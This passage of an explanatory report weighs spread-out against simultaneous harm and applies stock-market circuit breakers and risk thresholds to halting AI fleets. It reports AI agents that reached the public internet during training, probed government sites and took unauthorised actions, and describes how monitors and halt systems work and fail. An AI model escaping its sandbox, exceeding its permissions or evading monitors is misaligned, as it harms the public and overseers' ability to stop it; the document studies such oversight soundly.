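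Suppose Germany closed ten reactors, each with a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people. The closures would prevent one expected death a year. With the exponent of 1.4 from HSE's risk integral, that benefit is equivalent to preventing about 40 single deaths a year, still far below the 1,100 deaths it would have to outweigh. With an exponent of 2, it is equivalent to preventing 10,000, and the closures look worthwhile. The exponent would have to be at least 1.76 for the benefit to outweigh the deaths. Germans had other reasons to oppose nuclear power, such as radioactive waste, but aversion to accidents would justify the policy on its own only if it were very strong.

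Japan also stopped its reactors after Fukushima. Fossil fuels replaced them, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) compared regions with different price rises and found that as prices rose, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. An earlier estimate put deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima at 1,232.

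Those two numbers are too close to prove that the higher prices killed more people than the evacuation did, although the prices probably killed more people nationwide than in the 21 cities alone. Cheaper electricity or help with heating bills might have prevented many of the deaths from higher prices, even if no reactor had restarted.

People can make the same trade without any government policy. After hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths over the next 12 months with those in earlier years, and estimated that about 1,500 people died because of the switch, about six times the number of passengers and crew on the four aircraft.

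Su, Tran and colleagues (2009), in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, offered a different explanation, that stress may have made people drive worse. They found that the increase in road deaths was concentrated in the Northeast, near the attacks, where more drivers were also impaired by alcohol or drugs. Either way, the deaths would be a spread-out consequence of a single disaster, and any estimate of the attacks' harm should include them.

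### Harm to chatbot users

Chatbots are an early test of how people respond to scattered harm from AI. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so this was over a million people a week. Many of them would have had such thoughts anyway, and the estimate doesn't measure how many the chatbot helped or harmed.

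Two months earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old in California had sued OpenAI over his suicide. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has strong protections for different ages and wants to work with the states on rules for the industry.

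Florida's suit came about three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. California sued within about four months of the break-in at Hugging Face, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in November 2026. The difference fits the idea that people respond faster to a single dramatic event. But ChatGPT had few users at first, and by November other states had already shown they were willing to sue OpenAI.

The response to chatbots was still much faster than the response to tobacco. One likely reason is that a chatbot keeps a record of what it told each user. A family can show a court the conversation that came before a death, while a smoker's family has no comparable evidence about any one cigarette. Harms that leave no such record, such as slightly worse advice to millions of people, will probably take longer to reach a court. It is too early to know whether the lawsuits will make chatbots safer.

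### If the total is the same

Several of these arguments depend on spread-out harms adding up to a larger total. A hazard that nobody removes keeps killing people, and unrepaired damage can make the next harm worse. An analyst can include those later deaths in the estimate. Other arguments explain why people neglect scattered deaths, which is a reason to count each of them fully but not to count them for more than deaths in a disaster.

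Now suppose that exactly 1,000 people will die whatever anyone does, so attention, lawsuits and repairs can't change the number. Spreading out the deaths might still mean more bereavement, as in Schelling's example of the family deciding whether to fly on the same aircraft. Rheinberger and Treich give the probabilities for two travellers whose flights each have a chance p of crashing. The chance that exactly one of them dies is 2p(1 − p) if they fly separately and zero if they fly together, although the expected number of deaths is 2p either way. This gives a couple a good reason to share a flight, but it gives strangers little reason to do so.

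A long series of deaths could also keep people frightened for years. In the London Underground survey, most respondents thought separate accidents were worse than one large one. But if the 1,000 deaths are spread evenly over the next ten years instead of all happening today, the victims live an average of five years longer, which adds up to 5,000 more years of life.

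## What stock-market trading halts show about stopping an AI fleet

If a shared flaw starts to cause harm across an AI fleet, people may be able to halt the fleet before every copy fails. Since 1988, stock exchanges have used circuit breakers, preset rules that stop trading when prices fall far enough, with mixed results. Much of what exchanges have learned about thresholds applies to AI, but a market is easier to measure than a fleet and much easier to restart.

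### The American circuit breaker

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. The presidential task force that investigated the crash argued that it is better to plan a halt in advance, because extreme selling will otherwise stop a market through "chaos and system failure". A year later, exchanges agreed to stop trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400.

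The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and advisers from trading firms, shows how hard it was to choose these numbers. In 1988, 250 points was a fall of 12%. Share prices then rose for years, so 250 points became a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in 1997, but when the Dow first reached them that October, it had fallen by only 4.5% at the first threshold and about 7% at the second. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, found little sign that the market had needed a halt.

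In 1998, the exchanges switched to percentages, with the first halt at a 10% fall. That threshold was too high to stop trading in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell by about 9% and recovered within minutes. The exchanges revised the rule again in 2012, and it now measures the fall in the S&P 500, a broader index, from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Length of halt |
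|---|---|
| 7% | 15 minutes, if it happens before 3:25 pm |
| 13% | 15 minutes, if it happens before 3:25 pm |
| 20% | The rest of the day |

A halt covers all US stocks and stock options. The exchanges wrote the rule in advance and the SEC approved it, so nobody has to decide on the day whether to call a halt. A computer system checks the index every second and alerts the exchanges when the index crosses a threshold. To reopen, the exchanges hold an auction for each stock, collecting orders and setting a price that matches buyers with sellers.

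### Four halts in March 2020

The 7% threshold had never stopped trading until COVID-19 reached the United States. The S&P 500 then crossed it four times in eight trading days.

| Date | Time from opening to halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 4 minutes | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 6 minutes | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 1 second | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 3 hours 26 minutes | −9.8% | −5.2% |

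The halt system mostly worked. The exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities on time, and every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. CME, a separate exchange for futures (contracts on the later value of an index), was the slowest to stop. It took about a minute, with staff halting trading manually after a conference call.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without doing harm, since quoted prices soon became about as steady as on other days that spring. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, studied the same halts and found, according to DerivSource, that selling pressure eased afterward and prices reflected information better. Both groups represent the businesses that run the circuit breakers. Markets can also settle without a halt, and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates and announced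 emergency loans in the same week as the last two halts.

### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a halt may sell early so that they aren't stuck with their shares, and their selling pushes prices towards the threshold that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a mathematical model of a market with and without a circuit breaker. With one, prices became much more volatile near the threshold, which made a halt more likely. The paper's analysis of market data supported these predictions.

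A circuit breaker can still leave investors better off overall, depending on why they trade. Stopping irrational speculation can help them, but stopping trades that spread risk does harm, according to an earlier summary of the paper quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023).

China had the worst experience with trading halts. On 4 January 2016, it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and for the rest of the day after a fall of 7%. Prices crossed both thresholds that day and again on 7 January, within about half an hour of the opening. Regulators dropped the rule after four trading days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, made prices slower to adjust to news and contributed to speculation.

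Because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. The American thresholds of 1997 gave sellers a similar reason, because they were close together and crossing the second one late in the day closed the market until the next morning. Today's first two American thresholds are six points apart, and crossing the second halts trading for only another 15 minutes.

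The MWCB Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13% in March 2020. On 11 March the index fell 6.07% without reaching 7%, and after each of the four halts it fell further without reaching 13%. This is a weak test of the theory. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, so traders had little time to react to the threshold. A magnet effect could also make prices fall faster without pushing them to 13%. Still, the evidence suggests that regulators can keep the effect small by spacing the thresholds widely and keeping the early halts short. Nobody knows what traders would do near the 20% threshold, which would close the market for the day.

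Another possible remedy is to base the halt on how violently prices are moving instead of how far they have fallen. In the theoretical model of *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, such a halt attracts less of this selling.

### Halting one stock or one firm

A market-wide halt doesn't help when the trouble is in a few stocks. In the flash crash, about 14% of securities fell by more than 10%, some of them to a single cent, but the Dow didn't fall far enough to trigger a halt. Regulators then added limits for individual stocks. Each stock now has a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, typically 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes while the others keep trading.

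A market-wide circuit breaker may not stop a failure at a single firm. When the trading firm Knight Capital updated the software that sent its orders to exchanges, a technician missed one of eight servers. On 1 August 2012, old code on that server sent out unintended orders. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million. The overall market hardly moved, so the circuit breaker did not trigger.

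The SEC found that Knight's staff tried to repair the fault by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which made those malfunction too. Cancelling all of Knight's orders and blocking new ones could have limited the loss before anyone understood the cause.

American brokers already had to block erroneous orders, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for failing to do so. Exchanges later began to offer "kill switches" that cancel all of a firm's orders. Since 2018, the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. Knight's failure resembles an AI failure more closely than a market crash does, because the harm came from software that its owner could have switched off.

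### What would trigger a halt of an AI fleet

An AI fleet has no equivalent of a stock index, which is public, changes every second and means the same thing to everyone. Confirmed harms are the most meaningful measure, but confirming them may take days. Alerts from automated monitors arrive much faster but include false alarms. A sudden rise in similar alerts from customers who have nothing else in common would be good evidence of a shared flaw, though only someone who can see all those customers' alerts would notice the rise.

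The threshold has to allow for growth, as the exchanges learned when they set theirs in points. If a fleet normally has 50 minor incidents a day, a limit of 100 might work well. But if the fleet grows tenfold and stays just as reliable, it will have 500 incidents a day and exceed the limit every day. A limit per million actions avoids this, but it lets a larger fleet do more harm before anyone stops it. A sensible rule might combine a limit on the rate with a ceiling on total harm.

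A version of the magnet effect is also possible with an AI fleet. Customers who see a halt coming may rush through their most important work while the flaw is active, or move to another provider and overload it. This is a reason to make the first halt short or partial, as American exchanges do.

Exchanges can halt one stock, one firm or the whole market, and an AI halt needs a similar range.

| What stops | When it makes sense |
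|---|---|
| One copy | The fault comes from that agent's task or instructions |
| One customer's copies | The fault comes from how the customer set them up |
| All copies of one model | The flaw is in the model itself |
| All models from all providers | Failures are spreading between different models |

The last row has no practical counterpart for AI today. The United States has a small number of stock exchanges under one regulator, whereas AI providers operate in many countries and have no common halt. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) cites experts who doubt that a switch would be enough to stop even one model, because large models run in data centres around the world, some of which the developer may not control.

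Who can trigger the halt also matters. A company loses money when it halts its own fleet, and many of the people it protects are strangers, so it may wait too long. A government agency doesn't lose that money, so it may act too readily. An automatic rule avoids both problems during an emergency, if people can agree beforehand on what to measure.

### OpenAI's pauses and its central halt

OpenAI stopped parts of its work several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that after the Hugging Face break-in, the company paused research runs of its most advanced models if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of work separately before allowing that work to resume, starting with safety research. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI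 says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs continued, while the largest planned ones stayed on hold.

Before these events, OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model that reached a "Critical" level of risk until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes this promise as voluntary. In August, OpenAI said its model Astra might have reached that level in hacking. It continued some of Astra's training under stricter safeguards and paused the rest. Outsiders can't check whether a model has become "Critical" the way they can check whether the S&P 500 has fallen by 7%.

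The company also adopted a rule in August for its most serious alerts. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they should pause the activity, even if they are unsure the alert is real.

A month later, an agent in training reached the public internet. Stan reports that a monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. American exchanges test their circuit breakers together four times a year, which is an easy way to find such a fault before an emergency.

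OpenAI then paused all training and testing of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

In November, the company announced a central halt for its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works:

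1. A monitoring model examines what another model is thinking and doing. Depending on the risk, it alerts staff or pauses the task itself.
2. To stop a task, it sends the task's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the task asks for more output from the model, the computers that run the model check whether it still has permission, and refuse.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because those computers store permissions for a short time instead of checking them anew for every request. OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay, but detecting flaws earlier would prevent far more harm. Suppose a flaw causes 42 harms an hour, as in the earlier example of a fleet that takes a billion actions a day. With the timings of the September incident, it would cause about eight harms before the alert and 104 more before staff stopped it. A 35-second halt would reduce the 104 to less than one,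 but the first eight would still occur.

If Control Room breaks down, the computers refuse all requests until it is working again. This is safer than letting models run without a working way to stop them, but one fault could stop all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models. Control Room does not cover ChatGPT and other public services, which have separate shutdown procedures.

### Legal duties to be able to stop

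The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Congressman Ted Lieu's press release (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the department could step in when a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend.

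Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that the bill would cover systems that cost over $100 million to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model might therefore escape the duty in its first year on sale, when people know least about its flaws. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which could help the department prevent a second failure but is far too slow to limit the first. The Hugging Face break-in would probably not have counted, because it began during a test of an unreleased model.

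The bill was still in committee in late November. A rival Senate bill would leave the companies in control of the switch. Stan reports that one senator blocked that bill in September. The same month, California's governor ordered state officials to work on a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works.

Robotaxi companies in California already have a narrower duty. A 2024 law requires them to direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of a message from emergency officials. This is wiser than requiring the cars simply to stop, since robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco blocked fire engines.

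### When the halt does the damage

A fleet-wide halt is itself a simultaneous failure for everyone who relies on the fleet. On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services were down or badly impaired for more than four hours because of a change to the software that collects data about how its systems are running. Any automatic halt needs this kind of monitoring.

Whether to halt depends on how likely the alarm is to be true. Suppose halting a whole fleet costs its customers $40 million an hour, and a real flaw would cost $200 million an hour if the fleet kept running. A full halt is worthwhile only if the chance of a real flaw is above 20%.

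A partial halt can be worthwhile at lower odds of harm than a full halt. If only a few copies stop, their customers can usually switch to other copies, so the cost per halted copy is low. Suppose stopping half the fleet costs $10 million an hour, the cost grows with the square of the share halted, and the harm prevented grows in proportion to that share.

| Chance that the flaw is real | Net benefit of a full halt, per hour | Best share to halt | Net benefit of halting that share, per hour |
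|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$30 million | 12.5% | $0.6 million |
| 10% | −$20 million | 25% | $2.5 million |
| 20% | 0 | 50% | $10 million |
| 40% | $40 million | 100% | $40 million |

Operators could therefore halt a small part of the fleet first and extend the halt as evidence accumulates. But this works only if the harm builds up gradually. If one event could trigger the flaw in every copy within a minute, operators would have no time to extend the halt, and all the copies still running would fail.

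Stopping certain kinds of action is often better than stopping a certain number of copies. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI first stopped the runs that could execute code or reach the internet. A company whose agents both answer questions and make payments could block the payments and let the agents keep answering questions. Operators can also slow a fleet down. When one group of its models ran short of capacity, OpenAI turned away some requests to keep serving the rest. In an emergency, an operator could use the same method to give hospitals priority.

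An abrupt stop can also do damage. If an agent is stopped while moving a company's records, it may have deleted the old copy before finishing the new one. Exchanges avoid this problem because each trade is complete in itself. AI operators could let agents finish or undo the current step before stopping, but this would give agents with a dangerous flaw more time to do harm.

### Starting again

American exchanges reopen after 15 minutes whatever the cause of the fall. The pause gives traders time to take in the news and place new orders, and usually nothing needs repair. A flawed AI model will still be flawed after 15 minutes. A timer can set the length of a first, precautionary stop, but people need evidence that the flaw has been repaired before they restart the whole fleet.

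The backlog that builds up during a halt is another danger. If a provider receives a million requests an hour and can handle 1.25 million, a two-hour halt leaves 2 million waiting, and clearing them takes eight hours. Releasing them all at once could bring the service down again. In March 2026, an internal OpenAI system ran a large batch of queued operations at the same time, which reduced the capacity of several models for about half an hour.

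Exchanges now let futures trade for five minutes before stocks reopen, which gives traders an early indication of prices. AI operators can similarly restart a few closely watched copies first. After one of its models took actions that users had not authorised, OpenAI cut off its own staff's access to it. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company then built new tests from those incidents, improved the model's training and monitoring, and brought it back with restrictions.

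## Setting acceptable risk for AI fleets

Halting a fleet limits the damage after a flaw appears, but someone must first decide how much risk the fleet may pose while running. Regulators of dams, chemical plants and aircraft usually express such limits as how often a given harm may occur. The main American AI laws define how much harm counts as a catastrophe but set no limit on how often one may occur.

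### What the laws count as a catastrophe

California's SB 53 applies to developers of AI models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a "single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

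- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition. The governor signed this version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect in January 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the same thresholds and the single-incident requirement but also covers help with cyber weapons. The bill was in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports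 that the bill Anthropic circulated in Congress also sets its thresholds at 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion.

These definitions fit a single large attack much better than a flaw that harms many people separately. Suppose medical agents in 1,000 hospitals each approve one fatal dose on the same day. SB 53 does not define "incident", so a court would have to decide whether this was one incident with 1,000 deaths or 1,000 incidents with one death each. Even if the court decided it was one incident, it might not qualify, because an accidental overdose is neither murder nor assault, and the agents may not have evaded anyone's control.

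Scattered harm falls outside the definitions. A fleet that killed 3,000 people a year, one at a time, would never reach 50 deaths in a single incident. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 people but covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. If agents stole $1,000 from each of 2 million people over a year, the $2 billion total might have counted as one scheme under that draft, but each theft might be too small to qualify under the final wording.

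New York's law changed in a similar way. Maginative's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks* gives the original threshold as 100 deaths or $1 billion. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the 2026 amendment halved the number of people but also specified a single incident.

The duty to report covers more incidents than the definition of catastrophe does. In California and New York, developers must report any loss of control that kills or injures even one person. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The FRONTIER Act would classify any loss of control as a critical safety incident, even if it hurt no one. According to BillTrack50, it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but this power would probably not cover a fleet that kept killing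 people one at a time.

Developers who follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI estimate how likely a harm is and how large it would be. They can give the estimate as a probability distribution, a matrix or a score such as "moderate", as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. The format matters for fleets because a probability distribution would show the difference between 1,000 independent failures and one failure shared across the fleet, while a score of "moderate" could describe both.

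### What companies have promised

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use, but lets them choose those thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. No company stated the level of risk it would accept in terms of a combination of probability and severity.

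Some companies did specify how large a harm they meant. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so its financial threshold was hundreds of times higher than California's. But it was unclear what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. NVIDIA scored risks by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, but apparently did not connect the scores to particular scenarios.

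OpenAI and Meta also had criteria for which risks to include. One was whether the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", which gives sudden harms priority over gradual ones that people can repair.

Most companies instead relied on capability thresholds, which required them to add safeguards if a model could do something dangerous, such as give meaningful help to someone making a weapon. One advantage is that developers can test a model's abilities before release. However, Ziosi and colleagues object that such thresholds mainly show that harm is possible, and often omit outside factors that affect how likely it is. Fleet size is one of these factors. A model has the same abilities whether it runs as 10 agents or 10 million, but a shared flaw would do far more damage in the larger fleet.

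Several researchers have proposed limits on risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 paper by Koessler and colleagues that favours defining thresholds mainly by likelihood and impact. Raman and colleagues recommend comparing the likelihood of each intolerable outcome with its severity and adding a margin of safety. Their definition of intolerable risk explicitly includes cascading and simultaneous failures.

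People also disagree about who should set the limit. In aviation, the FAA rather than the manufacturers decides how often a catastrophic failure may happen. A September 2026 letter to US senators, published by ARI (2026), asks for government to set binding safety standards for AI too. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that senators were then considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Under such a duty, someone would still have to decide how much risk is reasonable.

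### A fleet that checks drug doses

A hypothetical fleet of 10,000 agents checks drug doses in 1,000 hospitals. Four software companies sell the agents, but all are copies of one model. The agents catch errors that would otherwise kill two people a day, or 730 a year, but they also cause some deaths.

| Failure | Deaths each time | Frequency per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
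| One agent approves a wrong dose | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| One hospital sets up its agents wrongly | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| An update makes every agent misread the dose of a common drug | 500 | 0.002 | 1 |

The fleet causes eight expected deaths a year. Suppose the regulator would accept up to ten.

### Choosing the unit

The regulator could judge each agent, each hospital, each software company or the whole fleet. A limit on expected deaths gives the same result at every level if each unit gets an equal share of it. The fleet is expected to cause 8 deaths a year against a limit of 10, and an average hospital 0.008 against a limit of 0.01.

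A rule that penalises large accidents can give different answers. Suppose the regulator uses a criterion line with slope 2, F = 10/N², and divides the 10 equally among the units. If the shared failure kills at most one person in any hospital, the results are as follows.

| Unit | Share of the 10 | Deaths per unit in the shared failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.001 | 0 or 1 | Pass |
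| Hospital | 0.01 | 0 or 1 | Pass |
| Software company | 2.5 | 125 | Fails by a factor of 12.5 |
| Whole fleet | 10 | 500 | Fails by a factor of 50 |

Every hospital could truthfully report that its agents were within the limit, because each hospital sees only a small part of the shared failure. The software companies see more of it, but the limit is still four times more lenient for each of them than for the whole fleet. A developer could exploit this by selling its model through more companies.

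The unit should therefore include everything that one cause could make fail before people have time to respond. For the dosing agents, this means all copies of the model. The unit might include several models if they share a flaw or depend on the same data centre, or only part of a fleet if some copies run an older version without the flaw.

American AI laws already place most duties on a model's developer, which is close to the right level. But a developer may not know where its model is running, because other companies adapt models and build them into their own products. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list these dependencies. If hospitals run downloaded copies of the dosing model, its developer may not be able to count the copies.

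The regulator must also decide whether the limits should grow with the fleet. If ten times as many hospitals use the agents and each agent stays as reliable, all three kinds of expected deaths rise tenfold, to 80 a year in total. The fleet also catches ten times as many errors, so a fixed limit of ten deaths would be hard to defend. The regulator could let the allowance for separate errors grow with use but keep a fixed limit for the shared failure, which would now kill 5,000 people. The developer could then expand only by making a shared failure rarer or by limiting how far it can spread.

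### Estimating how often each failure happens

Records can show how often single agents and hospitals make fatal errors. The shared failure may never have happened, so engineers have to estimate its frequency from the steps that lead to it, as they do for dams. Suppose:

- the developer sends out 20 updates a year
- one update in 100 contains a dangerous dosing flaw
- tests before release miss one such flaw in ten
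- hospital monitors then fail to stop the fleet quickly in one case in ten

The frequency is 20 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002 a year, or once in 500 years. The developer can count the updates exactly and can estimate the second and third steps by planting flaws in trial updates. The last step is the hardest to estimate. If the monitors are copies of the same model, they may miss the flaw whenever the agents do, in which case the failure would happen once in 50 years.

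Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar method for AI-assisted cyberattacks. Analysts choose representative scenarios, break each into steps and estimate how likely or costly each step would be without AI. They then use test results and other indicators to estimate how much AI changes that likelihood or cost. Researchers have applied this method to nine models of cyber risk.

The figure of 500 deaths assumes that the flawed doses kill 50 patients an hour and that people take ten hours to respond. A full estimate would include shorter and longer delays and how often each occurs, but one case is enough to compare the rules.

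### Adding the harm that simultaneity causes

The estimate of 500 deaths includes only those the wrong doses cause directly. The shared failure would also overload hospitals, remove the check that catches other errors and cause financial losses. The extra harm might look like this, with financial losses converted at $10 million per death.

| Harm from one shared failure | Equivalent deaths |
|---|---|
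| Direct deaths from wrong doses | 500 |
| Poisoned patients who die because intensive care is full | 400 |
| Deaths from other errors during a 50-day shutdown, at two a day | 100 |
| $2 billion in financial losses | 200 |
| Total | 1,200 |

The shared failure therefore does 2.4 times as much harm as the direct deaths alone, which raises its expected harm from 1 to 2.4 a year. In this example, the overload contributes most to the multiplier, which would be 1.6 if hospitals had enough intensive care beds.

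The lost chance to learn from early errors needs different treatment. Suppose tests predict six deaths a year from separate errors, but repairs after the first errors prevent two of them, leaving four. Repairs would not reduce the deaths from the shared failure, because it happens too fast.

This reduction is correct only if the original estimate ignored repairs. If the figure of six deaths a year comes from the records of a fleet in use, it already reflects earlier repairs, and reducing it again would make the fleet look safer than it is.

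### Three rules, one fleet

With these adjustments, the fleet has 4 + 1 + 2.4 = 7.4 equivalent deaths a year. The three rules give the following results.

| Rule | Result for the fleet | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 8 a year | 10 a year | Pass |
| Line with slope 2 | 500 deaths once in 500 years | 500 deaths once in 25,000 years | Fail |
| Expected harm with explicit terms | 7.4 a year | 10 a year | Pass |

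The explicit terms make the shared failure count for more and the separate errors for less. These changes almost cancel out in the total, but the shared failure now accounts for about 32% of the total, up from 12.5%.

The slope-2 line is much harder to satisfy. A limit of ten equivalent deaths a year would be as strict as this line about the shared failure only if one such failure did as much harm as 250,000 separate deaths, which would put the additional harm at about $2.5 trillion. An analyst who believed that could show it in the estimate, but no additional harm in this example is nearly that large.

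The frequency of the shared failure affects the other two rules most.

| Frequency of the shared failure | Expected deaths | Line with slope 2 | Expected harm with explicit terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 30,000 years | 7.0 (pass) | Pass | 5.0 (pass) |
| Once in 500 years | 8.0 (pass) | Fail | 7.4 (pass) |
| Once in 200 years | 9.5 (pass) | Fail | 11 (fail) |
| Once in 50 years | 17 (fail) | Fail | 29 (fail) |

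The explicit terms change the verdict only if the shared failure happens between about once every 240 years and once every 167 years. That range is narrow. Whether the monitors share the agents' blind spots makes a much larger, tenfold difference, so a regulator with limited time should investigate the monitors before refining the estimate of hospital overload.

The terms matter more when the developer has to choose what to improve. Suppose it can either prevent a quarter of the separate agent errors or send each update to a tenth of the hospitals first, but not both. If the flaw shows up before the other hospitals receive the update, the shared failure kills 50 people instead of 500.

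| Improvement | Reduction in expected deaths | Reduction in expected harm with explicit terms |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer separate errors | 1.5 a year | 1.0 a year |
| Updates in stages | 0.9 a year | About 2.3 a year |

Anyone who counts only direct deaths will choose to prevent separate errors. The explicit terms favour staged updates, because 50 poisonings would put far less strain on hospitals. Staged updates would also bring the fleet within the slope-2 line, which allows 50 deaths once in 250 years. They would not help against a flaw that stays hidden until every hospital has the update.

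### Whether to add more weight for size

The regulator can now decide whether to give 500 deaths at once extra weight beyond all their estimated effects. Surveys of the public give little support for this, and adding the weight may mean accepting more deaths in total. But a regulator may want it for a failure so large that a community could not recover, if the estimate leaves out the consequences for later generations.

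With HSE's exponent of 1.4, the 500 deaths would count as about 6,000 separate deaths, or 12 equivalent deaths a year. The fleet would then fail before the regulator added the explicit terms. If the regulator instead applied the exponent to the total of 1,200 equivalent deaths, the shared failure would count as about 41 equivalent deaths a year.

That second calculation may count the same harm twice. People often defend an exponent by pointing to overwhelmed hospitals and economic damage, which the 1,200 already includes. In this example, the explicit terms have the same effect as an exponent of about 1.14. Anyone who wants to use 1.4 after adding them needs a reason for the difference other than the harms already listed.

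An exponent could still be a useful shortcut where nobody has estimated the effects, because it is quick to apply and treats all fleets alike, whereas developers might keep arguing over each explicit term. But it gives the same weight to a failure that overwhelms hospitals as to one that kills the same number of people instantly, and developers get no credit for measures that reduce the overload.

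### If the frequency is mostly a guess

No fleet has caused a failure like the one in the example, so an estimate of once in 500 years may seem more certain than it is. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and tend to produce a very broad plausible range instead of a clear line. Ziosi and colleagues add that numbers can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

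A company that releases a model with certain safeguards has accepted the risk that remains, even if it sets no numerical limit. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders find it hard to examine this choice when the company hasn't stated how much risk it tolerates.

A regulator can also include its doubt about the monitors in the calculation. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that they share the agents' blind spot, in which case the failure would happen once in 50 years instead of once in 500. The average frequency is 0.8 × 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.0056 a year, or about once in 180 years. Expected harm with explicit terms rises to 11.7, which puts the fleet over the acceptable limit. The developer could then switch to monitors based on a different model, or provide evidence that the existing ones detect flaws the agents miss.

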